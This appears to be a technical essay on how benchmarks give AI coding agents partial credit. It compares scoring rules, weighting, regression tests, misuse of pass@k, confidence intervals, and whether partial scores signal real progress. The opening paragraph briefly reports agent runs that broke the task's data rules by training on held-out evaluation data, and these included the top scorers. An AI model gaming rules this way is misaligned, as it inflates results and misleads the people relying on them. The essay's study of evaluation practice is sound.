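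This strategy depends on a reliable check. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. A team that kept the top-scoring run would often have chosen one of these, so the researchers rejected all ten before choosing. The programs also kept only about a third of their gain over the original when tested on flights from the following year.

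## Ways of giving partial credit

Most runs on long tasks fail, and a strict pass rate gives every failure the same score of zero. A partial score distinguishes between these runs by measuring how much of the task each one completed, from 0 to 1. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues found that 50 of the 782 runs reached a partial score (R) of 0.95, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 did part of the work. Benchmarks calculate partial scores in different ways, and the same run can score 94% under one rule and 50% under another.

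### Five scores for one run

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let an online shop store several delivery addresses per customer instead of one. This imaginary task has four stages:

1. Change the data model, which defines how the shop stores addresses.
2. Update the API, the interface through which other programs read and write them.
3. Write a migration, a script that moves existing customers' addresses into the new format.
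4. Pass the integration tests, which check that the parts work together.

The grader has 50 hidden tests: 10 for the data model, 24 for the API, four for the migration and 12 for integration. The integration tests start from an empty database, so they don't need the migration. One run fails three of the migration tests and passes the other 47 tests, so it fails under strict grading.

The simplest partial score is the fraction of hidden tests passed, which is 47 out of 50, or 94%.

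Weighted checkpoints group the tests by stage or requirement, and the task's score is the weighted average of the group scores, as R is on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. With equal weights and all-or-nothing checkpoints, the run scores 3/4, or 75%. If the migration checkpoint can earn partial credit, it scores 0.25 for passing one of its four tests, and the run scores 81%.

Another rule counts the stages completed before the first failure and divides by the total number of stages. It suits tasks whose stages build on one another. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 73 such tasks, each requiring an agent to extend one feature through two to ten stages. The run in the example completes two stages before the migration fails, so it scores 50% and gets no credit for the integration tests.

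A lowered bar still gives each run a pass or a fail, but it accepts runs that fall slightly short, for example those that pass at least 95% of the tests. The run in the example, at 94%, would fail with that bar but pass with a bar of 90%. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 50 runs reach 0.95, compared with about 25 that reach 1.0. The best run by Kimi K2.6, with an R of 0.94, still counts as a failure with the 0.95 bar.

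Finally, a continuous quality measure shows how good a result is, such as how fast a program runs. Suppose the shop's API took 200 milliseconds to answer a query, the designers give full marks for 100, and the agent gets it down to 140. The agent has cut 60 of the 100 milliseconds needed for full marks, so it scores 60%. The designers could instead score the speed-up. The API is now 1.43 times as fast and the target is twice as fast, so the same result scores 0.43/1, or 43%. For tasks that require reproducing a published number, Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives full marks to results within a set tolerance and lowers the score linearly to zero as the error grows.

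| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pass | All 50 tests | 0% |
| Fraction of hidden tests | 47 of 50 | 94% |
| Weighted checkpoints, equal weights | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Stages completed in order | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Lowered bar of 95% | 94% is below 95% | 0% |
| Continuous measure of speed | 60 of 100 milliseconds saved | 60% |

An average partial score therefore means little unless the benchmark also states its rule.

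### Weights and pooling

Scoring by the fraction of tests passed weights each stage by its number of tests, which may not reflect anyone's judgment of how much the stage matters. In the example, the migration has only 8% of the tests, so failing most of it lowers the score by six points. If the stages had equal weights, the score would drop by 25 points. The designers might also give the migration three times the weight of any other stage, since a faulty migration could lose customers' data, and the run would then score 3/6, or 50%.

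The same problem arises when researchers combine tasks. They can calculate a score for each task and average the scores, or pool the tests from all tasks and calculate a single fraction. If an agent passes $a_i$ of the $m_i$ tests in task $i$, the two results are

$$\text{per-task average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{a_i}{m_i},\qquad \text{pooled}=\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

A per-task average counts every task equally. *Same Model, Different Harness* uses this method, so an agent that fixes seven of ten target tests gets 0.70 for the task, just as it would for fixing 70 of 100. Pooling the tests from all tasks instead gives more weight to tasks with more tests. In SWE-Marathon, the task with 68,186 tests would count about 5,700 times as much as the task with 12.

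A per-task average of this kind cannot be lower than the strict pass rate, because every strict pass adds a full 1. A score that pools the tests from all tasks can be lower, because tasks with more tests count for more. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 tasks that each require changes to two or more code repositories. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code solved 10.8% of the tasks but passed only 8.7% of the pooled tests for new behavior. All the tasks it solved were bug fixes, while nearly four fifths of those tests belonged to tasks that added features.

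*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) avoids both kinds of accidental weighting. It groups the tests by requirement, takes the share of groups that the final code satisfies, and averages this share over 61 tasks. A strict pass also requires the repository's existing functions to still work, but the partial score leaves this out, so a run can earn full partial credit and still fail.

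### When one stage depends on another

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit on 300 tasks in web applications. Each task has a small set of criteria, arranged in a graph that links each criterion to its prerequisites. In the online shop, for example, the API cannot store several addresses if the data model has room for only one. When a criterion fails, all criteria that depend on it also count as failed, including any the agent met. The partial score is the share of criteria that still pass.

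Suppose the shop's API and migration both depend on the data model, and the integration tests depend on the API. The table shows the score when a single stage fails, with equal weights.

| Failed stage | No dependencies | Dependency graph | Stages in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data model | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| API | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Migration | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Integration tests | 75% | 75% | 75% |

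Scoring the stages in order treats them as a single chain. This is too harsh when the migration fails, because the integration tests do not need it. *LoopsBench* (2026) allows for branches by sorting the parts of a task into layers according to what they depend on. The score is the deepest layer at which every prerequisite test still passes, divided by the length of the longest chain.

Scoring stages in order gives no credit for work after a failed stage, and most of that work fails anyway. In FeatureArc, agents passed the tests for a new stage in 70.2% of cases when the previous stage had passed, and in 22.6% when it had failed. Some of this gap probably exists because weak agents and difficult features produce failures at every stage. Still, scoring in order leaves out the 22.6% of cases in which the new behavior worked on top of a faulty stage.

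### Testing old requirements again

When an agent builds a program in stages, the grader must decide whether to rerun the tests from earlier stages. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with and without those tests. Its 36 problems have 196 checkpoints in total, and at each one the agent extends its own earlier code. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, then search by code structure, and then automatic fixes.

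Orlanski and colleagues judge each checkpoint in three ways. The strict score requires every test to pass, including all tests from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out those earlier tests. The core score covers only behavior that the specification states or shows in an example, so it also leaves out error handling and hidden edge cases.

GPT 5.5 passed 14.8% of checkpoints on the strict score, 28.1% on the isolated score and 66.8% on the core score. That is 29, 55 and 131 checkpoints out of 196, all from the same code. The isolated score is useful for diagnosis, because one uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint makes every later checkpoint fail the strict test. A user, however, needs a program whose old features still work. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. (These percentages pool the checkpoints, so a problem with eight of them counts for more than one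 with three.)

FeatureArc tests the complete feature on the final code, including the requirements from earlier stages. Across its ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed but only 28.5% of complete features did. The agents received no test results along the way and continued from their own code even when it was faulty. Reporting only the first stage would have more than doubled their measured success rate.

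### Final state or path taken

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench scores only what is in the container at the end. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) also scores the final state, on 108 computer-use tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Its grader compares the result with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, so agents can reach the goal by different routes. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%.

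WebArena-Pro also gives credit for actions. In one task, the agent has to read a chat history and create a file saying that a client meeting has moved. Two criteria cover the actions of opening the history and typing the file's name. The other two require that the file exists and that its text is correct. An agent that opens the history and types the name but never saves the file can earn 50%, whereas it would earn nothing if only the final state were graded. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol completed 62.3% of the WebArena-Pro tasks and averaged 75.0% in partial credit.

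Scoring the path helps show where an agent got stuck, but it may penalize an agent that finds a valid shortcut. Kerboua and colleagues reduce this risk by trying several kinds of grader in turn, including a language model. Scoring the final state avoids the problem, but gives no credit for good work that the agent later deletes or breaks. The checks must also cover the whole request. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route also earns credit.

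### Credit for doing nothing

Benchmarks built from real code changes use two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and passes once the reference solution is in place, so it checks the new behavior. A pass-to-pass test passes before and after, and checks that the agent has not broken existing behavior. An agent that changes nothing passes every pass-to-pass test.

Old tests usually far outnumber new ones. In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) turned 48 releases of open-source Python projects into tasks with an average of 81 fail-to-pass and 793 pass-to-pass tests each, or about ten old tests for every new one.

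In WideSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code passed 8.7% of the fail-to-pass tests and 97.2% of the pass-to-pass tests. With ten old tests for each new one, the pooled score would be

$$\frac{8.7\%+10\times97.2\%}{11}=89\%$$

The untouched repositories would score 10/11, or 91%, so this score doesn't mean the work is nearly finished. With WideSWE's real counts of 2,815 new and 22,139 old tests, the agent scores 87.2%, which is lower than the untouched repositories' 88.7%.

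A simple correction is to subtract the score $s_0$ of the untouched repository and rescale the result so that a complete solution still scores 1:

$$s'=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}=\frac{\text{new tests fixed}-\text{old tests broken}}{\text{all new tests}}$$

An agent that does nothing gets a corrected score of zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed about 244 new tests and broke about 624 old ones, so it scores −14%. The negative score is a little misleading, because a single bad change can make hundreds of tests fail, and all the broken tests were in about 4% of the repositories that had old tests.

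Averaging per task does not remove the problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a single run of Claude Code on each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks, without letting it run any tests. It solved one task. On the other four, it made none of the new tests pass, and on two of those it broke a total of 12 old tests. The published test counts also show what the untouched code would have scored.

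| | Strict pass rate | Per-task average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20% | 80% | 97% |
| Untouched code | 0% | 93% | 99% |

The corrected scores for the five tasks are 1, 0, 0, −1.25 and −7. The −7 comes from a task with one new test and nine old ones, of which the agent broke seven. This one task lowers the average to −1.45, which is useless as a summary. Subtracting the untouched code's score correctly gives zero to an agent that changes nothing, but a per-task average also needs a limit on the penalty for broken tests.

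Le and colleagues use a strict limit. Their Fix Rate is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixed, or zero if it broke even one old test. The five tasks then average 20%. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, use a milder penalty in a score for training agents:

$$p-0.1\times[\text{any old test broken}]-0.5\,b$$

Here $p$ is the share of new tests fixed, $b$ is the share of old tests broken, and the bracket is 1 if the agent broke anything and 0 otherwise. The fixed penalty of 0.1 ensures that one broken test among hundreds still matters. This score averages 7% on the five tasks.

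The Fix Rate suits developers who would reject any change that breaks existing functions, but one unreliable old test can reduce a run's credit to zero. Cui and colleagues' score is more lenient, though its penalties are arbitrary. Whichever score they use, benchmark designers should also publish the results for new and old tests separately, as Wang and colleagues do for WideSWE. A combined score can be the same for an agent that fixed little and an agent that fixed a lot but broke other things, even though the two need different improvements.

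### Tests are not attempts

The pass@k formula uses the number of independent runs of a task and the number that passed. Jiang and colleagues describe a mistake in which the programmer instead enters the number of tests in a single run and the number of those tests that passed.

In their example, agent A passes four of ten tests in its only run and agent B passes two of five. Both have passed 40% of the tests, and neither has solved its task. With $k=5$, the misused formula gives

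$$A:\ 1-\frac{\binom{6}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}=0.976,\qquad B:\ 1-\frac{\binom{3}{5}}{\binom{5}{5}}=1.000$$

These are the chances that five tests picked at random include at least one that passed. Agent B and the failed run in the online shop each have only three failed tests, so any five must include a pass, and both would get a perfect score. The result depends on how many tests the designers wrote, and is almost always far too high. One failed run per agent gives an estimated pass@1 of zero, and estimating pass@5 takes at least five separate runs of the task.

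In a simulation with three artificial agents, ten tasks and eight runs per task, the misused formula gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct scores were between 0 and 0.125. Jiang and colleagues describe the mistake as current practice, but they demonstrate it only in their own evaluation software, so how common it is remains unclear. A pass@k score with $k$ greater than 1 is a clear warning sign if the benchmark ran each task only once.

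## How partial credit changes precision and rankings

Ten of the 17 models on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench had no strict passes, so they tie on pass rate. Partial scores can rank them, but the ranking may be due to chance.

### Near the floor

Even with the passing threshold lowered to an R of 0.95, only 6.4% of runs pass, while 62.8% fall short but earn some credit. Li and colleagues count 50 passes and 90 near misses, which are runs with an R of at least 0.75 but below 0.95. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both have a pass rate of zero at this threshold, but Kimi K2.6 has an average R of 0.25 and five near misses, while Grok 4.20 averages 0.10.

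The two measures often rank the models differently. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.74. Ties alone would lower it only to about 0.98, even though 16 of the 17 models have the same number of passes at 0.95 as at least one other model. Some of the difference is probably luck, since most models have one to three passes and a single extra pass moves a model up several places.

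Pass rates are also low on LongCLI-Bench. Feng and colleagues ran nine agents three times on each of its 20 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5 both passed 16.7% of their runs, but Opus 4.6 completed 50.7% of the steps for new features and Opus 4.5 completed 47.1%. Step scores separate the commercial agents from the open models more clearly than pass rates do. The six commercial agents completed 39% to 51% of the steps, and the three open models, run in the OpenHands harness, completed 25% to 29%. The commercial agents with the fewest passes passed only two more of their 60 runs than the best open models.

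In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) recommend a weighted partial score as the main measure when hardly any runs pass. This helps only if the agents make some progress. On *SWE-Milestone* (2026), where agents extend a program over many stages, the best partial score was about 38% and the best pass rate about 13%. The 28 agents on *LoLBench* (2026), which uses large software systems, passed 3.4% of tasks on average and completed only 8.0% of the work, which leaves little for partial credit to measure.

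Lowering the pass threshold may not help either. In May 2026, *ProgramBench* tested whether agents could rebuild each of 200 programs from its documentation and a working copy. None of the nine models fully solved any task, and the best one passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks.

### How much partial scores vary

Let $s$ be a score between 0 and 1 with mean $m$. Squaring such a number never makes it larger, so $s^2 \le s$, and therefore

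$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathrm{E}[s^2]-m^2\le m-m^2=m(1-m)$$

The two sides are equal only if every score is 0 or 1. A pass rate therefore has the largest variance its mean allows, and partial scores with the same mean vary less.

But partial credit also raises the mean, and $m(1-m)$ is largest when the mean is 50%. Grok 4.5's pass rate of 28.3% has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. Its mean R of 0.51 could have a standard error as high as 7.4 points, so partial credit might widen its confidence interval.

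The limit on the standard error is useful when a benchmark publishes only averages. Kimi K2.6 leads Grok 4.20 by 15 points in mean R. With 46 tasks, the standard errors of their means can be at most 6.4 and 4.4 points. The lead is therefore at least 1.9 standard errors, and more if the same tasks were hard for both models, so it is probably real. Among the four models with one pass each, mean R runs from 0.27 for GPT-5.4 to 0.32 for GLM 5.2. The published distribution of scores suggests a standard error of about 5 points per model, so a 5-point gap would not be significant even if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.8. On 46 tasks, a good part of the ranking is still noise, even with the partial scores that Li and colleagues present as necessary for ranking models at this level of difficulty.

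Partial scores also vary somewhat less from run to run. On the 100 tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 got full credit on all five runs of nine tasks and on only some runs of another 38. If its runs were graded pass or fail, the standard deviation within a task would average 15 to 21 points, compared with 13.6 for its partial scores. The reduction is modest because a run that fails early also loses most of its partial credit.

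In *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), evaluations that stopped as soon as their estimates were precise enough needed 3% to 7% of the planned runs with continuous scores and 16% to 41% with pass/fail results. The continuous scores came from writing tasks and the pass/fail results from exam questions given to different models, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. The stopping rule depends only on the width of the confidence interval, which is not enough to show that one agent is better than another.

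### Precision is not separation

Telling two agents apart requires a gap between their scores that is large compared with its standard error. Partial credit changes both the gap and the standard error. The four imaginary agents below each attempt 46 tasks once and score 0, 0.5 or 1 on every task.

| Agent | Tasks scored 1 | Scored 0.5 | Scored 0 | Pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
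| A | 4 | 34 | 8 | 8.7% | 45.7% |
| B | 2 | 22 | 22 | 4.3% | 28.3% |
| C | 20 | 6 | 20 | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| D | 8 | 28 | 10 | 17.4% | 47.8% |

Agents A and B rarely finish a task, but A gets halfway much more often than B. Agent C finishes many tasks and makes no progress on many others, while D usually gets stuck halfway. The next table treats the agents' results as independent.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
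|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, pass rate | 4.3 points | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| A and B, mean score | 17.4 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| C and D, pass rate | 26.1 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| C and D, mean score | 2.2 | 8.3 | 0.3 |

Partial credit separates A from B even though it slightly increases the standard error. For C and D, it lowers the standard error but hides the difference between them. Choosing the scoring rule with the narrower intervals would therefore be a mistake in both comparisons.

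*Signal and Noise* (2025) reports the same pattern for benchmarks that developers use to make choices on small language models before training large ones. The ratio of the spread between models to the noise was a good predictor of whether a choice would hold up at the larger scale, but neither measure was a good predictor alone.

LongCLI-Bench has a real case that resembles C and D. When Feng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a human-written plan before it started, its pass rate rose by 42 points (from 16.7% to 58.3%), but its step score rose by only 15 (from 50.7% to 65.4%). The plan seems to have helped mainly with tasks that the agent could already partly do. Runs that fell short of the new requirements completed an average of 38% of the steps without the plan and at most 17% with it. To show the benefit as clearly as the pass rate does, the step score would need a standard error about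 a third as large as the pass rate's. Judging by the published averages and score distribution, its standard error is only slightly smaller.

When scores are truly continuous, converting them to pass or fail can discard a lot of information. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compared a small Llama model with a compressed version of it on TruthfulQA, a question-and-answer test that scored each answer by its word overlap with correct answers. Compression lowered the average score from 59.2% to 55.3%. The p-value for this drop was 0.00001 with the full scores but 0.042 when any score above 0.5 counted as a pass. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found a higher signal-to-noise ratio for continuous scores on every benchmark it compared. These tests consist of short, separate questions, so the results may not carry over to long tasks, where one early mistake can lose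 most of the credit.

### Intervals for a mean partial score

Wilson's formula and the other binomial methods need passes and failures, so they do not work for partial scores. The new-task formula for repeated runs still works, with each task's average score in place of its pass rate. If $\bar s$ is the mean of these $n$ averages and $\mathrm{SD}$ is their standard deviation, the interval is

$$\bar s\pm t\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}}{\sqrt n}$$

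where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It is 2.01 for 46 tasks and 2.09 for 20.

```python
from scipy import stats
# x: scores from 0 to 1, one row per task, one column per run
s = x.mean(axis=1)
stats.t.interval(0.95, len(s) - 1, loc=s.mean(), scale=stats.sem(s))
```

A bootstrap that redraws the task averages gives a similar answer. Both methods are unreliable when nearly all scores are zero, for the same reason that the normal formula fails when there are only a few passes. The fixed-suite formula also works with partial credit if $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)/(K-1)$ is replaced by the variance of each task's run scores divided by $K$, the number of runs.

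*Bank-World* is a good model of how to report such scores. It gives each agent's mean score with an interval, lists full passes separately, explains how it calculated both, and publishes every task's average score and number of passes. Gemini 4 Argon had a mean score of 0.513, with an interval of 0.363 to 0.662, on 25 banking tasks that it had to complete without further input from the user, with eight attempts at each. The interval comes from resampling the tasks 20,000 times while keeping each task's eight attempts together. A t interval calculated from the published task averages is slightly wider, at 0.351 to 0.675. Treating all 200 attempts as independent would give an interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.58, which is less than half as wide as it should be.

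Partial credit did not make Gemini's result more precise. Its pass rate was 38.5%, with an interval of 25.5% to 52.0%, which is a little narrower than the interval for its mean score. An attempt that fails any mandatory requirement scores 0, so most scores are still either 0 or 1. Of Gemini's 200 attempts, 95 scored 0, 77 scored 1, and the other 28 averaged about 0.92.

Partial credit reversed the order of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini. Claude had the higher pass rate (42.0%) but the lower mean score (0.438). More than half of the shift comes from two of the 25 tasks, on which Gemini averaged over 0.9 but passed only once in eight attempts. A paired comparison of task averages puts Gemini 3.5 points behind in pass rate (interval from 25 behind to 18 ahead) and 7.6 points ahead in mean score (15 behind to 30 ahead). Both intervals include zero, so the data don't establish which model is better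 on either measure.

Partial credit helped distinguish another pair of models. GPT-6.1 Sol led Claude Opus 5.5 by 20 points in mean score and 13 points in pass rate. After a correction for 24 comparisons, only the lead in mean score was significant.

### Ten checkpoints are not ten tasks

Suppose each of 46 tasks has ten equally weighted checkpoints, and an agent passes half of all 460. It is tempting to put 230 out of 460 into a formula for a single pass rate. But the checkpoints of one task form a cluster, because a program that does not compile fails all ten. The standard error is

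$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{460}\,(1+9\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between checkpoints of the same task and the bracket is the design effect.

| Correlation within a task | Standard error | Equivalent independent checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 points | 460 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 points | 84 |
| 1 | 7.4 points | 46 |

At a correlation of 0.5, treating the checkpoints as separate observations makes the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Splitting the tasks into more checkpoints would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only lower the standard error to 5.2 points, while adding more tasks can keep lowering it toward zero.

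The few published figures suggest that correlations around 0.5 are realistic. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), graders scored each report on five criteria meant to be distinct. The lowest correlation between any two was 0.45, and the five probably reflect only two or three underlying qualities. In the FeatureArc results on software features, agents passed a stage about 48 percentage points more often when they had passed the previous one, which implies a correlation slightly under 0.5 between neighboring stages.

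Averaging within each task first, as in the t interval, accounts for the correlation even when its value is unknown, because the standard error then comes from the differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same method for repeated runs. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, uses it because a pilot found a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task.

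### Credit below and above the reference

Most partial scores stop at 1, the score of a complete solution. If a task measures a quantity such as speed, a score can also reward a run for beating the reference solution. Dong and colleagues tested both kinds of credit by re-scoring published runs from five benchmarks in three ways.

The first score is pass or fail: a run passes if it reaches a reference, such as the median human contestant or an expert's speed-up. The second adds partial credit below the reference but none above it. The third gives credit on both sides. For a positive quantity $J$, such as speed, it is

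$$\frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. If an expert made a program twice as fast and an agent makes it four times as fast, the agent scores log 4 / log 2, or 2. An invalid solution scores 0. The cap of 3 keeps one spectacular result from dominating the average.

The table shows how many statistically distinct tiers each score finds among the top ten models (or all seven on SWE-fficiency).

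| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Pass or fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up code repositories) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |
| MLE-bench (data-science competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

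On ALE-Bench, five models reach the median human's score on 39 of the 40 contests. Partial credit below that score cannot separate the models because they almost never fall below it. Credit above it separates them into the same three tiers as the official contest scores. Dong and colleagues confirmed that the separation comes from credit above the median score by giving no partial credit below it and rewarding only the margin above it, which again produced three tiers. With 40 contests, the evidence is solid for at least two tiers and weaker for a third.

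Credit for results below the reference helped most on SWE-fficiency, where it raised the number of tiers from four to five. The benchmark's official score is also continuous, but it produces only one tier because it uses a harmonic mean, which gives very low values so much weight that failed tasks dominate the result. A poor averaging method can therefore remove more tiers than partial credit adds.

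On METR's tasks, partial credit produced the same three tiers as pass-or-fail scoring. The published scores are capped at the reference, so Dong and colleagues could not test credit above it, but it would probably have added little because so few runs exceeded the reference. On MLE-bench, both kinds of credit produced one fewer tier than pass-or-fail scoring, which already separated the leaders well. Extreme scores in some competitions also added noise.

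ALE-Bench also shows that the kind of credit that separates the top models changes as models improve. Among the 46 models released by the end of 2025, pass-or-fail scoring put the top ten in one tier, while credit for scores below the reference split them into two. Among the 95 later models, credit below the reference left the top ten in one tier, while credit above it split them into three. Raising the threshold to the contest winner's score split the top ten later models into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every contest.

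Many software tasks have no natural way to give credit for beating the reference. A bug fix is either right or wrong, and only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Dong and colleagues ran four models three times on 13 of those 18. On one task, every run by the three best models passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically achieved a 10.9-times speed-up and the other two achieved 1.3 times. Over all 13 tasks, the measured quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail results separated three. The extra pair was borderline (p = 0.03), so large differences on single tasks did not produce a clear ranking.

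Credit for partial solutions is therefore most useful when many runs end partway and the agents differ in how far they get, as on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Credit for beating the reference is useful when the leaders pass nearly everything and the tasks measure something that can keep improving. When pass/fail scores already separate the agents, both kinds of credit may add little. Researchers should choose the score before they see the results, for example by using a pilot with other agents. If they try several scores and publish the one that separates the agents best, some of that separation will be due to chance.

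## Whether a partial score means partial success

Kimi K2.6 finished no task on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, yet its mean partial score is 0.25. It is natural to conclude that the model did about a quarter of the work, and that it is more useful than Grok 4.20, which averaged 0.10. This reasoning has three premises:

1. A run that passes more checkpoints has done more of the work.
2. That work has value to a user, or it shows that the agent is close to finishing such tasks.
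3. The checkpoints measure the work fairly.

### Checkpoints and work done

On a single task, a run that passes 90% of the tests has almost certainly got further than one that passes 10%, but it may not have done 90% of the work. In *ProgramBench*, agents rebuild programs that they can run but not read, and hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, compare the new program's behavior with the original's. The benchmark's designers warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably match the share of the program that works. A single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so they consider the share useful only for comparing models.

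The mismatch arises partly because several tests may check the same behavior, which then counts several times. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a remade set of 50 tasks from a company that builds such tests, removes duplicates for this reason. It is also designed to avoid tasks that give most of their credit for a shallow interface, such as correct help messages in a program that does little else. Some tests are so weak that almost any program passes them. In ProgramBench's early test suites, a dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests on average. An automatic check for weak tests cut this to 3.7%, and the designers then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed.

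### What unfinished work is worth

Suppose a migration script moves half of an online shop's customer addresses into a new format and then crashes. Neither the old code nor the new code can now read all the addresses. A developer would restore the backup and start again. The half-finished migration is useless, and it does harm if nobody notices the crash.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, offers a case at the other extreme. It also asks agents to rebuild existing programs, including gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands. The best AI-written versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Strict grading counts that as a failure, but Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect. For a biologist who never uses that command, a score of 99.95% describes the program much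 better than a score of zero.

Most unfinished work falls between these cases. It saves time if a developer can find and fix the gaps in less time than doing the whole job would take, and a partial score measures neither of those times. The developer also doesn't have the hidden tests that would locate the gaps. At ProgramBench's launch, agents ended 98.1% of their runs by submitting voluntarily, although none of the programs passed all the tests. A user would have received those programs with no reliable list of what was missing.

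Designers can deal with some of this in advance. If half a migration is worthless, that checkpoint should be all or nothing.

### Stage scores and completion rates

Even if partly finished work has no value, it could be a good sign if it meant that the agent would soon finish whole tasks. A simple calculation shows how much an agent's partial score can differ from its completion rate. Suppose a task has ten required stages, and an agent passes each one independently with the same probability.

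| Chance of passing each stage | Mean stage score | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Equal gains in partial score can have very different effects on the number of finished tasks. Raising the stage score from 90% to 95% adds 25 percentage points to the completion rate, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds less than 0.2 points.

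In practice, stages are rarely independent, so an agent with a mean score of 90% can have a completion rate anywhere from 0% to 90%. On a ten-stage task, an agent that misses exactly one stage in every run averages 90% but never finishes. An agent that passes all ten stages in nine runs out of ten and none in the other also averages 90%, but it finishes 90% of the time.

The possible range is easy to calculate. Let $m$ be the mean partial score, $P$ the completion rate and $c$ the highest score that a failed run can get. Completed runs add $P$ to the mean, and failed runs add between zero and $c(1-P)$. Therefore

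$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)\le P\le m$$

If a task has ten equally weighted stages, each scored all or nothing, a failed run can score at most 0.9. A mean score of 0.95 then implies a completion rate between 50% and 95%, while a mean of 0.90 is consistent with any rate from 0% to 90%. The lower limit is above zero only when the mean exceeds the highest score a failed run can get.

Grok 4.5's mean score of 0.51 on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench is a poor guide to its completion rate, because a failed run can score almost 1. The mean alone is consistent with any completion rate from 0% to 51%. The strict pass rate was 19.6%. Publishing both figures is useful because readers can then calculate that failed runs averaged about 0.39.

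### Do partial scores predict later passes?

Partial scores might still predict which tasks the next generation of agents will solve. To test this, a researcher could record the partial scores of failed runs and check whether later models more often pass the tasks where those scores were high. The comparison would have to allow for task difficulty. On ProgramBench, largely the same programs are easier for different models to rebuild, so a high partial score may predict success no better than, for example, the length of the original program.

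There is little published evidence on whether a partial score means partial success. When ProgramBench launched, Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to solving tasks, while none of the three GPT models tested passed 95% of the tests on any task. Yet by the time Snorkel AI, an AI data company, interviewed the benchmark's lead author, John Yang, about a week later, a GPT model had just raised the strict pass rate above zero. One case can't settle the question, but this is not what one would expect if near misses reliably came before passes.

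A better test should be possible with a Stanford collection of *ProgramBench* results, which has fractional scores for each task from 12 models in 15 agent runs. Until someone runs that test, the claim that rising partial scores predict future completions is a plausible guess.

### Hidden tests of undocumented behavior

All nine models scored zero on ProgramBench's strict main measure at launch. On its looser measure, the share of tasks where a model passed at least 95% of the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.0%, Opus 4.6 scored 2.5%, Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.6%, and the other six scored zero.

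Under the strict measure, a task with 770 tests is impossible if even one of them checks something the agent could not have known. The 95% bar allows 38 of the 770 tests to fail, so a few unfair tests would matter much less.

The blog post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that such tests exist. It reports that the hidden tests for seqtk, a tool for analyzing biological sequences, use two subcommands that do not appear in the documentation given to the agent. A separate agent wrote the tests with access to the source code and tried to make them run as many lines of that code as possible. It could therefore find commands that an agent without the source would have no reason to try.

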